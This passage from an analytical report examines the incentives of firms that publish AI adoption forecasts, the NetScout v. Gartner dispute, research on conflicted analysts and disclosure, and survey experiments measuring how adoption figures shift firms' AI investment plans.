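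Neither kind of evidence shows how much adoption would have differed without the chart. The banks might have spent the same money on the same technologies on a consultant's advice. Analysts' accounts of their own influence may also be biased, because influence is part of what they sell. Pollock and Williams acknowledge that the extent of the shift towards deciding "through" hype "remains to be demonstrated empirically", and they call for studies that compare markets and follow them over time. Similar caution applies to forecasts of AI's capabilities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that models based on trends in computing power "increasingly shape expectations and investment" and ask for independent tests of these models.

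Gartner's rules might make it possible to test whether the Hype Cycle affects sales. If analysts remove a technology only because it has been on the chart for three years, and not because its prospects have changed, a researcher could compare its later sales with those of a similar technology that is still listed. A drop in sales after removal would suggest that the listing had been attracting buyers. When Gartner dropped "Big Data" from the chart, many people in that industry were mortified, and commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled. Their alarm shows that they thought a place on the chart mattered to customers, but it doesn't show whether any customer bought less.

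## Who pays for AI forecasts and who bears the cost of their errors

Most AI forecasts are free to read. Forecasters cover the cost by selling something else, which readers who believe the forecast are usually more likely to buy.

| Forecaster | What it sells | What it gains if people believe the forecast | What it loses if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Advice and help with installing AI | New projects | Some repeat business, and any fees that depend on results |
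| Vendor | Software, chips, computing power | Earlier and larger orders | Money spent on capacity that nobody uses |
| Analyst firm | Subscriptions, advice, conferences | More executives who want guidance | Subscribers, if they remember the forecast |
| Bank | Share and bond issues, trading, research | More deals and more trading | Investors' trust, and money it has lent |
| AI laboratory | Access to its models | Customers and capital | Possibly the company, if it has borrowed against the forecast |
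| Academic | Usually nothing directly | Citations, grants, advisory posts | Standing among colleagues |

### What AI brings in

Consultancies publish some of the most quoted AI forecasts and now earn a large part of their income from AI work. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Is Coming for the Consultants. Inside McKinsey, 'This Is Existential.'* reported in 2025 that advice on AI and related technology made up 40% of McKinsey's revenue. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had revenue of $14.4 billion in 2025, over 40% of it from AI and technology services, and its AI services grew by 25% (BCG, 2026). Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026) put AI services alone at a quarter of the total, or about $3.6 billion. If that share and the 25% growth rate are both right, AI services accounted for roughly $0.7 billion of BCG's $0.9 billion revenue growth that year.

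In October 2026 BCG forecast that AI infrastructure would need $2.6 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, and argued this was feasible. Its news page listed the forecast below an announcement of a joint investment with Microsoft. That investment made BCG hardly a neutral judge of whether the revenue would come, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

AI is a smaller part of the business at Accenture, which installs and runs technology for large companies. The trade publication CIO Dive put its revenue from generative and agentic AI at $2.7 billion in the year to August 2025, about 4% of the total, and its new AI contracts at $5.9 billion. Financial analysts expected those contracts to reach $9.3 billion the following year, according to S&P Global (2025). In December 2025 Accenture reported new AI contracts worth $2.2 billion for the first quarter. According to the research firm Constellation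 Research, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, then said it would stop publishing the figure because AI was now part of nearly everything it did. That may well be true, but nobody outside Accenture can now check the $9.3 billion forecast.

Consultancies can also lose when people believe their forecasts. *AI替代咨询师，为什么埃森哲收入还在涨？* (王, 2026), an article on why Accenture keeps growing while AI replaces consultants, describes an IBM project in which six people working with AI did what had once taken a team of 30. In June 2026 Accenture's shares fell by a record 20% on fears that AI was disrupting consulting, according to *Accenture stock drops 20%, buys $4.18bn of cybersecurity* (Dina, 2026).

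A vendor's adoption forecast is close to an advertisement. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $13 billion a year. Overestimating demand also costs vendors money, because data centres stand idle if the customers don't come. Vendors therefore have a much stronger reason to be accurate in their private plans than in the forecasts they publish.

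AI laboratories have to persuade investors as well as customers, because they pay for computing power long before it earns anything. They typically charge by the token, a fragment of text, so they need firms to use their models heavily. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI and Anthropic were securing people to install AI in companies "to accelerate adoption and to drive token usage". Some of the laboratories' forecasts are gloomy. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Gloomy forecasts can help sell AI, but they also invite regulation, so their gloom is weak evidence of the motive behind them.

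Banks earn fees when companies issue shares or bonds, including to pay for data centres, and when investors trade. Optimism about AI encourages both. But some of a bank's clients want to bet against AI companies and will pay for a sceptical view. That may be one reason Goldman Sachs published its estimate that AI could raise world output by 7% and later reported that its analysts had not found a link between AI and productivity across the economy.

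Gartner gains from interest in AI, whether or not AI succeeds. In Gartner's *FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), its chief executive, Gene Hall, called AI "our highest demand topic" and said the firm had more than 200,000 client conversations about it in 2025. Pessimistic forecasts can prompt such conversations too. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which gives executives in charge of such projects good reason to consult an analyst.

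Gartner's policy statement, *Independence and Objectivity*, says that the company doesn't sell or install technology, that its analysts may not own shares in companies they cover, and that the "vast majority" of its revenue comes from users of technology rather than suppliers. But suppliers also pay to exhibit at its conferences, which brought in $645 million of its $6.5 billion revenue in 2025, and the value of its contracts with them grew by around 5% that year, while its total contract value grew by 1%. Despite interest in AI, total contract value was only 1.7% higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier (Gartner, 2026).

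Academics have less money at stake, but a striking forecast brings them attention. This gives them a reason to publish a memorable number, though not necessarily a high one, since Acemoglu's 0.7% became famous for being low. Some also work for companies with an interest in the answer, as most of Eloundou's team did at OpenAI.

### From the analyst to the buyer

In November 2026 IBM offered visitors to its website *Predictions 2027* (2026), a set of AI forecasts by Gartner's rival Forrester, in exchange for filling in a registration form. The forecasts cover AI spending and governance, among other topics, and IBM tells executives in its introduction that they will need to rethink their technology investment priorities. IBM filed the page under its software for managing technology costs, so an executive who registers tells the sales staff for that software who they are and that they are thinking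 about what AI will cost.

Executives can see inflated forecasts even if nobody in this chain lies, because vendors choose which forecasts to pass on. Forrester's analysts may believe what they write, IBM can pass the forecasts on unchanged, and the executive gets a useful document for free. Suppose five honest analyst firms forecast adoption of 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and vendors distribute only the two highest. The average forecast is 40%, but an executive who reads only the free copies sees an average of 55%. In the invented proportional market, firms that fully believed those copies would raise adoption by 6 points.

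Reprints that vendors buy can reach far more readers than an analyst firm's own subscriptions do. The court record in a dispute over a 2014 Gartner report shows that 40,000 subscribers could read the report and just over 4,000 did. Vendors bought the right to share online reprints, which readers viewed about 18,700 times. Gartner does not allow reprints to endorse a product, and it denies that influence over its content is for sale.

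### The dispute over NetScout's rating

NetScout Systems, an American maker of network-monitoring tools, sued Gartner after being placed among the "challengers" in a Magic Quadrant instead of the "leaders". It claimed that Gartner gave better ratings to suppliers who bought its consulting services. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc* (2020) sets out the facts in the light most favourable to NetScout. In that account, analysts who sold consulting to suppliers also helped to rate them, and Gartner judged those analysts partly on the revenue they brought in. One complained in an email that NetScout, unlike its competitors, did not buy advisory services.

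The timing looks bad for Gartner. On 2 December 2013, a draft chart placed NetScout among the leaders. On 3 December, NetScout turned down a paid advisory day. On 4 December, a new draft placed it on the line between leaders and challengers, and on 5 December, after the analyst had adjusted the weights of the criteria, it was a challenger.

But the court found no credible evidence that money had affected the rating. The two suppliers that spent the most on Gartner's consulting ranked no higher than NetScout, and NetScout's own expert found a link between spending and rank only by leaving them out. The adjustments also lowered almost every supplier, so NetScout's position relative to the others hardly changed.

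NetScout lost mainly because the judges considered the rating an opinion, which nobody can prove false. In 2010 a federal court in California had reached the same view when another supplier, ZL Technologies, sued Gartner, and held that a rigorous mathematical model does not turn a ranking into a fact. The Connecticut judges also compared Gartner's claims to be objective with puffery, the vague boasting that the law expects no reasonable person to rely on. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", although the judges had found only that there was no proof of bias.

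### What happened with stock analysts

Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasters who profit from AI publish higher forecasts than those who don't, but economists have measured the equivalent for stock analysts. A bank earns a fee for taking a company public, and its own analysts then advise investors whether to buy the shares.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 American companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the bank that had managed the sale issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. A share's price rose by 2.7% on average when the bank's own analyst recommended it, against 4.4% when the analyst worked elsewhere. Investors therefore discounted the banks' recommendations, but not enough, because the shares that banks recommended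 for their own clients later did worse than those recommended by other analysts. This gap also appeared between each bank's recommendations for its own clients and its recommendations for other companies, so poor analysts can't explain it, although some may have sincerely overrated companies they knew well.

*Are Small Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, 2007) examines who is misled by analysts' stock recommendations. It matches recommendations with trades on the New York Stock Exchange from the end of 1993 to 2002, attributing trades under $20,000 to small investors and trades over $50,000 to large ones. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", so they treated each recommendation as roughly one grade worse than it sounded. They discounted further when the analyst's bank had a business relationship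 with the company. Small investors bought after both "buy" and "strong buy", did nothing after "hold", and made no extra allowance for the bank's conflict of interest. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, but large investors sometimes split their orders into small ones, which would understate the difference between the two groups.

*Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), a later paper by the same two economists, found that analysts with a conflict of interest were more optimistic than others in their recommendations but not in their earnings forecasts. Anyone can check an earnings forecast within months, and professional investors do. Recommendations are vaguer, and small investors are the ones who follow them. Forecasts of AI adoption in 2030 give an exact number, as earnings forecasts do, but nobody can check them for years.

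If AI buyers behave like investors, a large bank with its own AI specialists will discount a consultancy's forecast, while a firm of 50 people may take it at face value, though no one has tested this on software buyers. In 2003 ten large American banks paid about $1.4 billion to settle regulators' charges over biased research, and had to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Consultancies face no similar rule, and the partner whose name is on a forecast may also be selling the AI project.

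### When forecasters disclose a conflict

The usual remedy is to tell readers about the conflict of interest. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of coins in jars they saw briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Another participant, who could examine the jars closely, advised each of them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In half of the cases where the adviser earned more for a high guess, the person guessing knew about that incentive.

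Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 if their conflict of interest was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. After disclosure, the people guessing discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses were less accurate and they earned less than people who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and some felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

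The same three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but people discounted biased advice properly if they saw unbiased advice at the same time. Sunita Sah and two of the three showed in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that disclosure can make people trust an adviser less yet feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. That pressure is probably strong in a meeting with a consultant and weak for someone reading a white paper alone.

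Disclosure worked better in other experiments. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when clients could also punish advisers. Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict often avoided having one when they could. A consultancy that earns a quarter of its revenue from AI can't avoid the conflict without changing its business. IBM's name at the top of a registration page already discloses the vendor's interest, so the laboratory evidence gives little reason to think that a longer notice would help.

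### White papers and statements to investors

American law treats a forecast differently depending on who might lose money by believing it. Investors can sue a company that misleads them when they buy or sell its shares, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, can bring charges. Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 to stop investors from suing over every missed target. It protects a listed company from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements if the company labels them as such and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it does not prevent the SEC from bringing charges.

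This is why companies' financial results end with long lists of risks. Gartner (2026) warned investors that its results might differ materially from its expectations for many reasons, including its ability to keep pace with developments in AI. Forrester's notice on the IBM page is only three sentences long and says that the forecasts draw on the best resources reasonably available and that opinions may change. It also mentions Forrester's other products.

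A white paper for customers normally falls outside these rules because its readers are buying software or advice, not shares, though a listed vendor could still be liable if investors relied on it. Customers can sue under contract law or laws against deceptive advertising, but a forecast is an opinion about the future, so they face the difficulty that defeated NetScout. They would have to show that the forecaster didn't believe the forecast or implied false facts. Investors have more protection, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a company selling shares can be liable even for an honest opinion if it leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion and the omission misleads investors.

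Enforcement so far has mostly concerned claims about what AI products already do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising over $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when workers in the Philippines did much of the work by hand. That month the Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in tests.

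The FTC has also acted against promises about the future, but only specific ones. In 2024 it sued Ascend Ecom, which told customers that its AI tools would soon earn them thousands of dollars a month from online shops. Each customer could check that promise against a bank statement, whereas a forecast that AI will add $4.4 trillion to the world economy contains no promise to any particular person.

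### Who carries the loss

Firms that buy AI because of a wrong forecast are the first to lose. Suppose a firm reads that its rivals will all have AI agents by next year and pays a consultancy $10 million to install some, with a fifth of the fee depending on results. If the project fails, the consultancy gives up $2 million, while the firm loses $8 million, its staff's time and whatever else it would have done with the money. Consultancies are starting to share more of this risk. Schweizer told the Journal that three quarters of BCG's largest AI projects had variable fees, though well under a third of its other work did. According to 王, over 65% of Accenture's new contracts in fiscal 2026 had fixed prices, so Accenture bears the cost if the work takes longer than planned. But these terms cover only how well a consultancy carries out the project, not the forecast that persuaded the client to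 start it.

Buyers complain about the results. In a survey of 751 large organisations, 87% said consultancies had not eased their staff's fatigue with constant change, and 37% said consultancies had added to their difficulties, according to *Consultancies at risk of contributing to AI change fatigue* (2025). The survey's sponsor, Emergn, sells a different style of consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, as the forecasters do in theirs.

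Workers can lose even if they never see the forecast. An employer who cuts staff too early because AI is supposed to replace them can hire again, often at lower cost, but the people laid off don't get back what they lost. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. Five or six years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. They were mostly industrial workers in a deep recession, so office workers today might recover faster.

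Taxpayers bear part of the loss when a government buys systems that don't work or grants tax breaks for data centres that then stand half empty. Small investors lose money if they buy AI shares at prices that only the most optimistic forecasts could justify. Neither group can usually recover anything from the forecaster, who mostly loses reputation.

### The case for interested forecasters

Reputation and repeat business may still keep forecasters fairly honest. A consultancy that wants to keep its clients for decades would lose them if it frightened them into useless projects. But an analyst at Forrester wrote in *The Future Of AI Consulting Services Is Disruptively Bright* that consultancies "have gotten a free ride on risk" and that clients who received bad advice just didn't hire them again. The same analyst rates AI consultancies and ends by inviting them to get in touch. Not being hired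 again is a real penalty, but clients can impose it only if they connect a failure with the advice, and by the time a forecast for 2030 can be checked, the partner who signed it and the executive who believed it may both have left.

Forecasters with a financial stake in AI also know things that outsiders don't. By December 2025 Accenture had put advanced AI to work at 1,300 of its 9,000 clients, so its staff could see which projects stalled long before this showed up in official statistics. Academics rarely have such access. But clients who pay for AI projects are keener on AI than other firms, so a forecaster who generalises from them will overestimate adoption, even without meaning to. The banks that Michaely and Womack studied knew their clients better than outsiders did, and their recommendations still did worse.

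In *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research* (2009), Lily Fang and Ayako Yasuda found that stock analysts with a strong personal reputation, measured by a well-known annual ranking, resisted conflicts of interest better than others. Working for a prestigious bank did not have this effect by itself. But most AI forecasts circulate under a firm's name, and few readers could name the person who made one.

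## Experiments that gave firms forecasts and adoption figures

However reputable the forecaster, a forecast affects adoption only if firms at least partly believe it and then act on it. Since 2024, economists have measured both steps by building small experiments into surveys of firms and managers. Five of these experiments concern AI and allow rough estimates of pass-through, which is how much adoption changes when people see a forecast above their existing beliefs. Most of the five gave respondents measured facts rather than forecasts, so applying the estimates to AI forecasts requires caution.

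### From a figure to a plan

In an information experiment, researchers first ask each respondent to estimate something, such as the share of competitors that invest in AI. They then show the true figure, or a forecast, to a randomly chosen group and ask all respondents what they expect to happen and what they plan to do. Because the group is chosen at random, its firms should be similar to the others in size, industry and enthusiasm for AI. If the two groups' later answers differ by more than chance would explain, the figure caused the difference.

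Suppose two firms both believe that 16% of their competitors invest in AI, when the true share is 28%, and only the second firm is shown the true share. The first firm then expects 24% of competitors to invest next year and plans to put 8% of its own investment into AI. The second expects 28% and plans to put in 10%. The information raised the second firm's expectation by four points and its planned AI share by two, so the slope is half a point of planned AI investment per point of expected competitor adoption.

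The weight a firm puts on the new figure is harder to work out, because the first firm also expected growth without learning anything. Economists therefore separate two quantities. The first is the weight, w, which gives the firm's revised belief about today as (1 − w) × 16% + w × 28%. The second is how many points the firm adds to its forecast for next year for each point it adds to its belief about today. Economists can estimate the second quantity directly from the data, and the product of the two by comparing informed and uninformed firms that started with the same error. Dividing the product by the second quantity gives the weight.

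The uninformed firms must also answer the second question, because people often change their answers when asked a similar question again, if only to correct a typing error. Finding that firms that expect more adoption also plan more of it would not show that expectations affect plans, because a chief executive who loves AI may assume that everyone else does too. Researchers therefore use only the part of each change in belief that the random information produced.

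### How far firms misjudge their competitors

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment within the Bank of Italy's yearly survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,000 firms guessed what share of their competitors, defined as companies in the same sector and size class, used advanced technologies, meaning AI and robots. On average, they guessed 24.6 percentage points too low.

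Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran a larger experiment in a survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission in the last quarter of 2025. The 3,316 firms in their sample, from twelve euro-area countries, were mostly small companies, more than half of them with fewer than 15 workers. By June 2025, an average of 28% of firms in these countries had invested in AI. Firms in the experiment estimated that about 16% of similar firms in their own country had done so.

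Published figures for the size of this mistake differ. The paper's introduction gives 14 points for competitors at home and 7 points for similar firms in Germany, France and Italy, but the summary for general readers in the ECB's edition gives more than 20 points. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), which seems to describe the same trial, reports that about 80% of firms guessed too low and that the average gap was about 18 points. Subtracting the average guess from the average share gives 12 points.

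Part of the disagreement may come from what each figure averages. If 80% of firms guess 18 points too low and the other 20% guess 12 points too high, the errors partly cancel and the average guess is 12 points too low. This does not easily explain a figure above 20 points. An error of 12 to 14 points best fits the rest of the results.

Some of the apparent error in firms' guesses may come from the survey itself. The "true" shares came from an earlier round of the same survey, with an average of 56 firms in each group of similar companies and only three in one group. Managers may also disagree about what counts as investing in AI, since 70% of the firms said they used it at least occasionally. Baumann and colleagues think these problems are minor, because small samples would make guesses look too high about as often as too low.

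Firms also seemed to know little about AI investment in their own country. In the paper's charts, the share of firms investing in AI was lowest in Greece, at 18%, and highest in Austria, at 37% (the text gives 20% and 48%). Greek firms guessed 10% for their country and Austrian firms 18%, a much smaller gap than the actual one. Firms generally thought that Germany, France and Italy were ahead of their own country, although half of the twelve countries were above the average for those three.

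By the end of 2025, companies had been publishing forecasts of rapid AI adoption for years, yet the typical firm in this survey still underestimated how many of its competitors had invested. An accurate figure was therefore more likely to raise firms' expectations than to lower them. The forecasts may never have reached small firms in Portugal or Slovakia, or their managers may have thought they were about other firms.

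### What the figures did to AI budgets

Baumann and colleagues had interviewers tell half of the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The informed firms then expected 27.9% of competitors at home to invest over the next twelve months, while the others expected 23.6%. The informed firms also planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, over a fifth more than the 8.33% the others planned.

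When firms that had guessed too high learned the true share, they lowered their expectations and their plans, so the information did not simply promote AI.

The firms put a weight of 0.35 on the new figure for domestic competitors and 0.65 on what they had believed before. For each point by which they raised their expectation of domestic competitors, they raised AI's share of their own investment by 0.57 points. They gave the figure for foreign competitors a similar weight, 0.36, but it made no clear difference to their plans. The estimated slope was −0.22, which Baumann and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

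Pass-through is the weight multiplied by the slope, so here it is 0.35 × 0.57, or about 0.2. At that rate, a credible figure ten points above what a firm believes would raise AI's share of its investment by two points. The 0.2 is probably a little too high. It assumes that firms raise their forecast for next year by one point for every point they raise their belief about today, but these firms raised it by only 0.75. Allowing for that gives 0.15, as does dividing the 1.8-point effect by the 12-point error. Comparing how strongly plans depended on the size of the error in the two groups gives about 0.1.

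In this calculation, a firm's belief is about the share of its competitors that invest in AI at all, while its plan is about the share of its own investment that goes to AI. If every firm in a country spent 1% of its investment on AI, the first measure would be 100% and the second 1%. So a pass-through of 0.2 does not mean that, for every ten points by which a forecast exceeds firms' beliefs, two more firms in a hundred adopt AI.

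This also means that researchers can't put the 0.2 into the response function and solve for a stable forecast. That worked in the invented proportional market because the forecast and adoption were in the same units. Here, researchers would instead need the effect on whether firms invest in AI at all. Baumann and colleagues' estimate of that effect was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Among the uninformed firms, 78% already planned to spend something on AI, which left little room for an increase.

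The slope of 0.57 also describes some firms better than others, because the method gives most weight to firms that had made the largest mistakes or changed their minds most. A firm that already knows its market, or that ignores surveys, might react much less.

### Robots but not AI

In the Italian experiment, Cullen and colleagues asked firms what share of competitors would use advanced technologies by 2027 and whether they themselves planned to, which measured beliefs and plans in matching units. Roughly 44% of firms that had seen the true share planned to use robots, compared with 38% of those that had not, a difference of 6.7 points. Each extra point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own chance of adopting robots by 0.704 points. Baumann and colleagues report that the Italian firms gave the new figure a weight of 0.26, so pass-through for robots was about 0.18 (0.26 ×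 0.704).

For AI, Cullen and colleagues found no significant effect, even among the firms that had underestimated their competitors most. They say their sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, AI use was already high, which left less room to raise it. But 27% of the firms used AI and 23% used robots, so current use hardly explains the difference, and this reason would hold only if firms' plans to use AI were already high. Second, AI is newer and firms often use it experimentally, so they may react more cautiously to what others do. This reason seems better, because a competitor that has installed a robot has probably calculated that it is profitable, whereas one that has bought some chatbot subscriptions may just be trying them out.

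Two less interesting explanations are possible. The estimates combine AI and robots when measuring what firms expect of competitors, and manufacturers may have read the figure as news mainly about robots. The result may also be partly due to chance. If the information had no effect on robot plans, a difference this large would still appear about three times in a hundred. With two technologies tested, the chance of at least one such result is nearly six in a hundred.

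Another problem with the Italian data is that firms shown the true share had given more accurate first guesses than the other firms, which should not happen if they guessed before seeing it. Some respondents probably went back and corrected their answers. Cullen and colleagues replaced the first guesses with statistical estimates of them, which they think weakened the measured effects, if anything. The weight and the slope depend on the first guesses, but the 6.7-point difference does not, because it comes from a simple comparison of the two groups.

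Neither experiment found a clear effect on whether firms would use or invest in AI at all. In the euro-area experiment, the information clearly changed how much of their budget firms planned to spend on AI. The Italian experiment found no clear change in AI plans, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments measured different outcomes.

### Competition or learning

A firm may respond to its competitors' adoption of AI because it fears that they will undercut it or take its customers, which economists call the competition channel. It may also infer from similar firms' purchases that AI is probably profitable, which economists call the learning channel. A monopolist has no competitors, so only the learning channel could affect it, through firms in other markets.

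Forecasts can influence adoption through fear of competitors or through learning. A firm that fears its competitors may buy AI without believing it is useful, as long as it expects them to buy it. A firm that is trying to learn treats the adoption figure as evidence about the technology, so an inflated figure misleads it. It should stop paying if the system disappoints, whereas a firm that fears its competitors has reason to continue for as long as they do.

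In the euro-area data, firms with close competitors responded more strongly. The slope was 0.84 for firms with below-median sales and 0.43 for larger firms. It was 0.80 in markets with many competitors of similar size and 0.42 in markets that a few firms dominate. Firms that exported little also responded more than heavy exporters. These differences fit the competition channel, but in each comparison the information changed one group's beliefs too little for a reliable estimate.

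The Italian results point weakly the other way. The effect on robot plans was somewhat larger in markets dominated by a few firms and among firms that charge well above their costs. Those differences could be due to chance, but Cullen and colleagues conclude from them that learning must play some part. Zoë Cullen, Ester Faia and Ricardo Perez-Truglia worked on both experiments, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

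A German experiment found signs that adoption figures affect firms through both learning and competition. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, told some firms how widely their industry used AI. Firms that already used it cut their prices. They had little to learn about whether AI worked, so they were probably preparing for competitors with lower costs. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business. The news should have worried them if they had mainly feared falling behind, so learning that AI works seems the likelier explanation.

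The euro-area firms may have ignored the figure for foreign firms because foreign firms are not close competitors, not good examples, or both. If other firms respond the same way, worldwide forecasts such as Gartner's may influence a European firm less than a modest figure for its own industry and country. However, the experiment did not give firms figures for the United States, where many of the best-known AI products come from.

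### Good news and bad news

The figures in these experiments were neutral in tone, but Merritt and colleagues tested good and bad news, using the two videos that drew on Goldman Sachs's research. They ran the experiment on 24 and 25 November 2025 with 1,995 managers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Of the managers, 40% saw a neutral video about AI companies, 30% saw one about AI's productivity benefits, which also used McKinsey's 2023 report, and 30% saw one about AI's potential to displace workers. Each video lasted about two minutes.

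The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans to adopt AI, argue for it or hire staff. The results rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the managers' answers varied). The displacement video reduced their willingness to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with about half of the neutral group.

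The same formula helps explain the difference. If a forecast matches what managers already believe, the gap between the two is zero and the forecast changes nothing, however much they trust it. Before the videos, more than 70% of the managers felt positive about AI, and about three quarters said their teams used it every week. The productivity video did make managers more willing to argue for AI if their teams used it little or their executives gave it little support. But only 13% of all the managers had expected AI mainly to displace workers, so the displacement video differed from what most of them expected.

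The displacement video discouraged adoption about equally by making AI's benefits seem smaller and its risks seem larger. It also reduced managers' intentions to hire or keep staff by 0.2 standard deviations. The effects on adoption and hiring were both larger among managers who had planned to hire. A forecast of job losses could therefore prevent some losses, because managers who adopt less AI give it less chance to replace workers, and cause others, because managers who hire less reduce the number of jobs without using AI. The result also counts against the idea that frightening stories about AI help to sell it, at least to the managers who would introduce it.

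Employers in another experiment reacted the opposite way to a seemingly similar message. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and kept 1,736 answers. They randomly divided the respondents into four groups and showed three of them an official assessment of how much of the work in their offices computers could already do. The assessment, from the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, put the share of core tasks that computers could do at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors.

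Nearly all the advisers had guessed lower. For tax clerks, 99.3% did, though guesses could not exceed 100%. Advisers who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 13 percentage points for clerks and 9 points for their own profession. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points, from 71% to about 81%, and more of them saw automation as an opportunity. They expected profit growth to be 2.6 points higher, but their plans to hire and dismiss staff did not change.

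The circumstances of the two groups probably explain much of the contrast. Three quarters of the tax advisers were self-employed and would keep the profits from automation themselves. An official schedule fixes many of their fees, so an office that works faster can serve more clients at the same price. Clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. The managers on Prolific mostly had no such stake in the profits, and a fall in staff numbers could shrink their teams. The messages also differed in form, since a score for tasks is not a forecast of job losses.

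The official score, like the exposure ratings that the displacement video drew on, estimates what software could do. It does not predict what offices will do with that software, but it still raised adoption plans.

### From plans to purchases

Most of these effects are answers to a survey question that followed the information by a few minutes. The table gives the main results.

| Study | Who took part | What the informed group saw | Effect on beliefs or plans | Later behaviour |
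|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menkhoff | German firms, June 2024 | Measured productivity gains, or adoption in their industry | Firms thought AI more productive | Adoption a year later more likely if the respondent had high decision authority |
| Brüll and colleagues | 1,736 German tax advisers, November 2024 to April 2025 | Official scores for tasks that computers could do | AI adoption plans up 9.4 points | Job advertisements unchanged |
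| Cullen and colleagues | About 3,000 Italian firms, 2025 | Competitors' use of AI and robots | Robot plans up 6.7 points, no clear effect on AI | Not yet measured |
| Baumann and colleagues | 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries, late 2025 | Competitors' investment in AI, at home and abroad | AI's share of planned investment 10.13%, against 8.33% | Not measured |
| Merritt and colleagues | 1,995 American and British managers, November 2025 | A video on productivity or on lost jobs | No average effect from the first, a fall of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations from the second | Not measured |

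People who have just read a figure about AI may give the answer they think the researchers want. This probably does not explain all the results of the euro-area experiment, where firms that had overestimated their competitors' adoption lowered their own plans and the foreign figure had no effect. Firms trying to please the researchers would probably have raised their plans in every case. But even a sincere plan may not lead to adoption, because the budget can go elsewhere or the system can fail in testing.

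Only Menkhoff followed firms long enough to see whether they adopted AI. The study's registration, *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024), describes a plan to survey about 6,000 German firms between 3 and 26 June 2024 and divide them into three equal groups. One group learned about recent studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI. Another learned how many firms in its industry had used AI a year earlier, according to the same survey. That figure was probably too low, since adoption was growing. The last group received no information.

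Both kinds of information raised firms' estimates of how much AI could increase productivity, even among firms that were already optimistic, though respondents remained as uncertain as before. One year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the information had raised their beliefs and the respondent had high decision-making authority. This is the strongest evidence so far that a change in beliefs about AI, and not just in stated plans, leads firms to adopt it.

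The condition about authority makes sense, since an accountant who fills in a questionnaire but cannot approve a purchase has little chance to act on what they learned from it. Still, this is a subgroup result, and those are more convincing when researchers name the subgroup in advance. The public part of the registration lists AI adoption as a main outcome and does not mention decision authority, although part of the analysis plan is not public. The result also does not mean that the information raised adoption among all the firms that received it.

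The 17 months between the two experiments may explain why Menkhoff's result differs from the productivity video's lack of effect. In June 2024, a measured productivity gain from generative AI was new information to many German firms. By November 2025, most American and British managers already thought well of AI. A favourable forecast may therefore increase adoption more when a technology is new than when buyers can judge it from their own use.

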